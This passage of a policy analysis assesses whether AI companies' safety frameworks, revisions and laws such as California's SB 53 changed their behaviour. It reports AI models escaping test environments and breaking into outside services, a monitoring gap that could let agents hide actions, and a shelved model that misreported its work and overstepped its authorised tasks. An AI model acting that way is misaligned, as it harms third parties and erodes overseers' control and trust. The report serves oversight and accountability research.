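The scores also suggest that the Seoul deadline mainly produced thin documents. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29%, while the nine that published afterwards averaged 16%. The early companies may simply be more committed, and they have had longer to revise their texts, since the study scored recent versions. G42 had the best score of the later group, 24%, but the study discloses that SaferAI, which graded the frameworks, had helped write G42's.

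Like the scores for the White House commitments, these are based on what companies write down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse than the documents. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a published description of the model and its tests). The company's draft framework from February had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyberattack ability. The final version, published in August, dropped the thresholds. A framework also earns marks under the study's criteria for describing a process, whether or not the process is good, so a company could score for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

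### How companies changed their promises

A company that can rewrite its framework at any time can loosen a promise before it becomes burdensome. Zhu examined how often companies do this and whether they tell readers. He compared consecutive versions of seven companies' frameworks, 12 pairs in all, and divided them into 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly it binds them, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

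He then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Let $M$ be the number of material changes. Of these, $A$ are announced, meaning that the account would tell a reader that this commitment changed and in which direction. Another $P$ are partially announced, because the account mentions the commitment or its general type but not what happened to it. The remaining $S$ don't appear in the account at all. Zhu's silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

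$$\text{strict} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026 shows how the measure works. Zhu found 61 commitments, of which 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, so $M = 5$. Anthropic had published a redline (a copy with every edit marked), which showed all five changes, so both rates are zero. If a reader had only the two written summaries that came with it, three changes would count as announced, one on how the company uses internal feedback about its risk reports as partially announced, and one on which internal models those reports must cover as silent. The strict rate would then be $(1 + 1)/5 = 40\%$ and the lenient rate $1/5 = 20\%$.

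Across the eight pairs for which a company had published an ordinary account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) counted as silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. These totals exclude two groups of revisions. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, which count as fully disclosed and would lower the rates. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, and treating its 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. xAI also appears to have broken the promise Seoul signatories made to give public reasons when their approaches changed.

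Some of the unannounced changes were substantial. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, but the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. OpenAI did not include this change in its 12-item list of changes. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 dropped its promise to pause on its own, but did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

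Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", but the revised version referred only to "historical rates". xAI had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and later replaced this with general language about acceptable risk. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and such edits make that harder.

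The 75% figure leaves out new commitments. Companies added 173, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, and if these are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. A weaker rule also does not always conflict with the Seoul pledge. Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now says it may release one if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The signatories had promised to withhold a model only if safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, so Meta's new rule is closer to the pledge than the old one, though it gives the company more room to decide in its own favour.

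Companies were more open about strengthening a promise than about weakening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer intent to conceal. The people who write the summaries may be more interested in what they have added.

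The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed and uncertain cases. Other runs and versions of Claude then served as the check. Two of these agreed with the final codes nearly always on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On the second question they scored 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions. Using Claude to judge Anthropic's documents alongside those of its rivals is also awkward, although Zhu released every code and quotation for others to inspect.

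The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to these judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is no comparable figure for other industries' safety documents, so nobody can tell whether 64% is unusual. The finding that companies have mostly loosened their existing promises is more robust. It holds whichever company is left out, and the two other versions of Claude found much the same on a sample.

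### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader assessment, which grades nine companies on practices that go beyond their frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI. It organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The grades come from seven outside experts, who read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in up to six areas. The overall grade is the average of all six, so it also reflects matters such as military work and the treatment of whistleblowers.

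Two of the areas relate directly to the Seoul promises. "Safety Frameworks" covers the published documents, and "Risk Assessment" covers the tests companies have run on their current leading models.

| Company | Signed Seoul pledge | Has a framework | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
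| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F |

The institute had its own panel grade the frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores. Z.ai and Alibaba have no frameworks but each received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations that apply to them. The reviewers, who were human experts, also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally, which fits Zhu's results.

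The Risk Assessment grades are more informative about behaviour. The panel still relied mostly on what companies disclosed, and five of the nine had also answered a survey, so openness will have helped a company's grade. All five companies with a framework received higher grades than the four without one. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed in Seoul but published no framework, received the same F as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign. In this small group, signing alone is not associated with better testing.

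Publishing a framework is associated with better testing grades, but the timing suggests that the Seoul pledge doesn't deserve much of the credit. The three companies with a C+ for testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline and received a D+ and a D- respectively.

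## Company decisions when models reached danger thresholds

Some models have now reached the thresholds at which a safety framework becomes burdensome to follow. xAI released Grok 4 anyway, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each restricted models they considered dangerous since May 2025, and each paused some of its training in 2026. Some of these decisions followed a written rule, while others are better explained by something else, such as a security breach.

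### Stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels. Under ASL-2, which covered all of its models until May 2025, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

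The second condition puts the burden of proof on the company. It is very hard to establish whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon, so a rule that required proof of danger might never take effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 without having determined whether the model needed it. To meet the standard, Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and blocks uses of concern as they happen. More powerful classifiers later look for attempts to get around the safeguards. Some users are exempt from the blocking.

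The order of events supports the view that Anthropic's policy influenced its decision. The policy was 20 months old when the company activated the protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic began work on the stronger standard to prepare for future models, when its latest one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. Concern for its reputation might have led Anthropic to take some precautions anyway, but that explains less well why it adopted this particular package under the conditions its policy had set.

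About a week before the release, Anthropic revised the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model weights. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating just as a model triggered ASL-3 for the first time. The revision suggests that Anthropic adjusted one requirement to what it could deliver, but the threshold didn't change, so the revision doesn't undermine the claim that the policy led to the new safeguards.

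OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as "High" for biology under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached that threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the policy defines the threshold.

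In both cases, the company's framework is the best explanation for the safeguards. Neither decision followed a publicly known disaster, and California did not yet require developers to follow the frameworks they published. But both companies still sold their products. The safeguards required engineering work and computing power and annoyed some customers, a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model.

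### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about the company's safety announcements, cites a later statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

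If that is right, restricting the model was a costly decision, but according to the model's system card, it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic made the choice at its own discretion, citing the danger of cyberattacks. The policy may have contributed indirectly, because a company that has to test every major model is more likely to employ people who would notice such a danger.

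Anthropic could have had other motives for limiting the release of Mythos. A developer short of computing power might prefer to sell a large new model to only a few customers at first. Calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises it, and a Tech Trenches post compares the announcement to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2. Even if the limited release was a real sacrifice, it may not have reduced the risk by much. According to the same post, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

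### The Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

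OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed Astra's designation as Critical, the first at that level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. The paper defines Critical in almost the same words as the earlier announcement, so OpenAI did not move the threshold while deciding whether Astra had crossed it.

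OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

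OpenAI nevertheless began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after the designation. The framework allows this if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judged that they did. When it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a minimum score for release, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance.

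OpenAI's account of its monitoring allows a rare comparison within one company over the same few weeks. After the summer's security incidents, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it suspected on 7 August that Astra had critical abilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties this extra requirement directly to the threshold. The incidents and the public pressure were the same for both models, so they can't easily explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly.

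Astra was also more capable, so a careful company might have monitored it more closely even without a written threshold. The framework's effect is hard to separate from that of legal risk, because by 2026 California law required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI had already faced a dispute over whether it had done so with GPT-5.3-Codex. The threshold is still the best explanation for the extra monitoring and the restricted cyber functions, but a much weaker one for the training pauses of the same summer.

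### The training pauses of August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved.

| 2026 | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|
| July | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restores the work case by case |
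| By 4 August (inferred) | Begins a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announces that Astra may be Critical and pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter controls |
| 18 August | Discloses the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts that run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical |
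| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models again |
| 28 September | Confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumes training |

When OpenAI disclosed the first pause on 18 August, it named both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The dates suggest that the breach prompted this pause. OpenAI said the two-week pause was already over, so it must have begun by 4 August, but the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level only on the night of 6 August. Staff may have seen worrying results a few days earlier, but *Path to Astra* also describes this pause as a response to the breach. The longer hold on the largest run could have had both causes.

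OpenAI also conceded that its framework had not covered the problem. Before the breach it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools, and afterwards it called for an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was already revising the document, but the breach changed the company's practice before its written rules. OpenAI's guidelines for documenting safety before training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, followed on 28 September, when the company was still preparing a framework to codify them.

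Legal exposure probably explains less. In *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from its policy team, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask if the law had already clearly required this. A company whose models have just broken into other firms' computers has reason to fear lawsuits from the victims, but that fear is itself a result of the incident.

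OpenAI describes the cost as great but gives no figure. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The pause was partial, because smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the live internet by exploiting software flaws and faulty settings, and OpenAI then made repairs.

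Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

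The incidents seem to have had a lasting effect on routine practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company considered it responsible to train frontier models only if they had no live internet access, and it monitored all internal deployments that used tools.

Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, it reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. The two companies had different frameworks, and Anthropic had not designated a model as Critical. Both had discovered break-ins by their own models, so the incidents explain the pauses better than either framework does.

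### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

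None of this amounts to crossing a capability threshold, because Jain objected to how the model behaved, while the Critical level concerns what a model is able to do. OpenAI had already discussed this kind of behaviour on 1 September, when it praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never tried. So the company did not invent the criterion to justify the cancellation, but it had published no minimum standard that a later model would have to meet.

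Commercial caution could have produced the same decision. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle complex work with less human help. Customers who delegate such work have good reason to avoid a model that oversteps its instructions and then misdescribes the result. The decision also came during the September training pause, amid scrutiny of an earlier incident in which an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. The company's developer conference was the next day, which made a disappointing announcement more awkward but would have made a defective product even more embarrassing.

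It is difficult to judge how much OpenAI gave up by shelving the model. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said it would release more models soon, so it still had plenty to sell. Shelving the model was nevertheless a bigger sacrifice than adding a classifier, and OpenAI's November account cited it as an example of taking more time to meet safety standards. That account says the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may review such decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. It doesn't say who decided to shelve this model or on what date.

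### How the companies loosened their promises to stop

Anthropic weakened its most demanding commitment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, Anthropic was already withholding Mythos in February, so it dropped the commitment when it already had its most powerful model. No evidence has emerged that Mythos would have triggered a pause under the old policy. The timing is still uncomfortable, because a commitment to pause matters most when a company's models are becoming dangerous.

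Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. Amodei made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

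OpenAI had used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it added its clause on adjusting safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. The company said that before making any adjustment, it would confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Such clauses can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer's safeguards block 99% of attacks and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. The first developer could drop to 70% and still claim to be more protective. Tech Trenches made a related objection to a later Anthropic proposal to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected more broadly to letting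 the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

OpenAI did not invoke its clause in its posts about Astra in August and on 1 September. In November the company complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The clause would have let OpenAI avoid that disadvantage if it had been able to show that a rival was less careful. So far there is evidence that the company has weakened its promise, but none that it has used the weaker version to lower its safeguards.

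Anthropic, too, has done more than its new policy seems to demand. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart.

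Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company could check the original start date. But Anthropic first disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's essay, which came out eleven days after the shares began trading. The prospectus doesn't rule out a commercial motive for the delay, since stolen weights would hurt shareholders as well as the public. Anthropic also kept selling new models, and released updated versions of two of them on 9 November.

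Anthropic therefore made the known safety decisions that required its largest sacrifices, on Mythos and on the November delay, without a rule compelling it to. One reading is that the old pledge mattered little and that the restraint came from the company's leaders. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is less favorable, arguing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act. Anthropic also made both decisions while it thought it had a lead or at least a strong position. They are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were behind, which is when the old pledge would have bound it and the new policy does not.

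### Which decisions pass the order-of-events test

The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent can be credited to the companies' safety frameworks. Each company had published a rule, announced or made preparations, and acted when it could no longer show that its model was safely below the threshold. The extra controls on Astra can also be credited to the framework, but only in part, because California's law and the alarm that followed the Hugging Face breach contributed too. The sequence of events suggests that the breach led to the two-week pause in August, and the incidents are also the obvious cause of the September pause and of Anthropic's paused environments. No published threshold called for the restriction of Mythos, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's November delay.

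Company records could settle these remaining cases. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful document would be a written standard for honesty and staying in scope, dated before the test results. Minutes recording that OpenAI's safety staff recommended against release and commercial managers objected would show that the safety process changed the outcome. The process changed much less if the product team had already decided that customers wouldn't trust the model. For Mythos, Anthropic's forecasts of available computing power would show whether it could have served the model to the public in April. The training schedule from before the November delay would show how much time the company gave up and whether the secure computing clusters would have been ready sooner.

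Correspondence with lawyers, insurers and officials would help show whether legal exposure or political pressure came first. Researchers would also need the files on models that came close to a threshold and went on sale without new safeguards, because companies have an incentive to publicise decisions that make them look careful. An evaluator working inside a company could collect some of this evidence. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how fast its models were improving, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

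## California's SB 53 and the European code

Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks California law. Previously, a company that did so risked little more than embarrassment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The European Union has parallel rules for general-purpose AI models. Companies have had to follow them since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

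### How a framework becomes a legal duty

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its strictest duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain what these companies must do:

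- publish a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their model weights, and then comply with it;
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
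- give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who go to the authorities.

Large developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must summarise the risk assessments that their framework calls for. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. A company can be penalised for a missing document, an unreported incident, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to follow its own framework.

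Legislators softened the bill shortly before they passed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The amendments also made the assessments of internally used models confidential, which left outsiders with less evidence to judge whether the law works.

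The EU requires any developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Further safety duties apply once training a model has taken 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice details how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter.

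| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sets the safety standard | The company, in its framework | The company, within minimum requirements |
| Outside testing | The framework must describe the company's approach | Independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer |
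| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

The code is more demanding than SB 53. For example, it recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before its release, and it requires security against insiders as well as outside thieves. Meta refused to sign the code, but it is a poor comparison group because the AI Act still binds it, and it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

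### New documents from companies that already had one

There is no sign that either law led any developer to publish its first safety framework. All 12 Seoul signatories with a framework had published it more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and no other signatory had published one by September 2026. The laws did lead companies that already had a framework to write a second one.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and designed it to satisfy the new law, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest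 model releases*. OpenAI told Forlini that the document explains how its existing practices align with "specific regulatory requirements".

The contents of OpenAI's document also suggest that regulation, particularly the European code, influenced it. The document covers the same four risks as the code: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's list omits manipulation and includes crimes, such as extortion and theft, that a model commits on its own. OpenAI is unlikely to have arrived at the European list independently, three months before the Commission's power to fine began.

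These second documents probably did not make anything stricter. Gallagher describes Anthropic's as much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's legal duties therefore came from a vague document, and its detailed promises remained voluntary. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could still have rewritten it, but ignoring the promise while it was in force would have been an offence.

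A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules they can easily meet. Fines would add to a similar pressure that safety staff felt even when the rules were voluntary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

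A company can't fully escape SB 53 by splitting its promises between two documents, because the law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that boasted about a voluntary policy it wasn't following could still be breaking the law. But the late amendments excused statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which is a fairly generous defence.

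### The alleged breaches

The first dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that the measures in place might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

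OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two independent critics of the company, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the rule is very weak, because the safeguards depend on an ability the company cannot reliably detect. By contrast, Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 required safeguards until the company could rule the danger out.

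The second set of allegations concerns the new framework, in which OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the four risks and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them.

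OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed all three models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. For cyber risk, this is a reasonable defence in substance, since the public learned more from that designation than it would have from a number between one and three. The defence is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so using the framework did not make up for the missing assessment. OpenAI may have assessed the risk privately, but its published reports don't include an assessment.

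If the allegation is correct, the law changed OpenAI's documents but not what the company reported about its models. The new rules led OpenAI to add loss of control to its list of risks, and it then released three models without publishing the assessment it had promised. It released one of them after its own agents had escaped from a test environment.

Gallagher also questions Google's conduct. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance improves materially, but a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the launch, it published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro,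 which Gallagher suspects was the model users had been running all along.

All of these accusations come from one campaigning organisation, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. But they show how SB 53 has changed what critics can argue. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, the model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on a test for which xAI had set a limit of 50% a week earlier. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model, and critics could only complain. Since January 2026, critics have been able to call similar conduct a possible violation of SB 53, though only the attorney general can take it to court.

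### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, one of the most serious known failures to control AI agents, although SB 53 did not require it to. The incident fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

The types of incident that developers must report help explain why. Three of the four in Kodama and Chen's summary involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and nobody is known to have been hurt in this breach. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. That could plausibly include agents escaping from a test environment, but evidently the law did not cover this breach. OpenAI therefore published the news by choice or because the victim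 had already gone public, not because of SB 53.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

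The request was only partly the reversal that news reports described. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill did not exist until 7 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB53* (2025). OpenAI probably opposed SB 1047 instead, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

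The request is weak evidence that SB 53 had changed OpenAI's attitude, because the breach happened between the two positions and is a more obvious cause. Self-interest would also explain the request. OpenAI had already begun monitoring its training runs, which takes considerable computing power, so the amendment would mostly burden competitors that had not. The amendment could still be a good one, and if it passes, it may be the first part of the law to require a safety practice that some developers had never promised.

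### California's lawsuit

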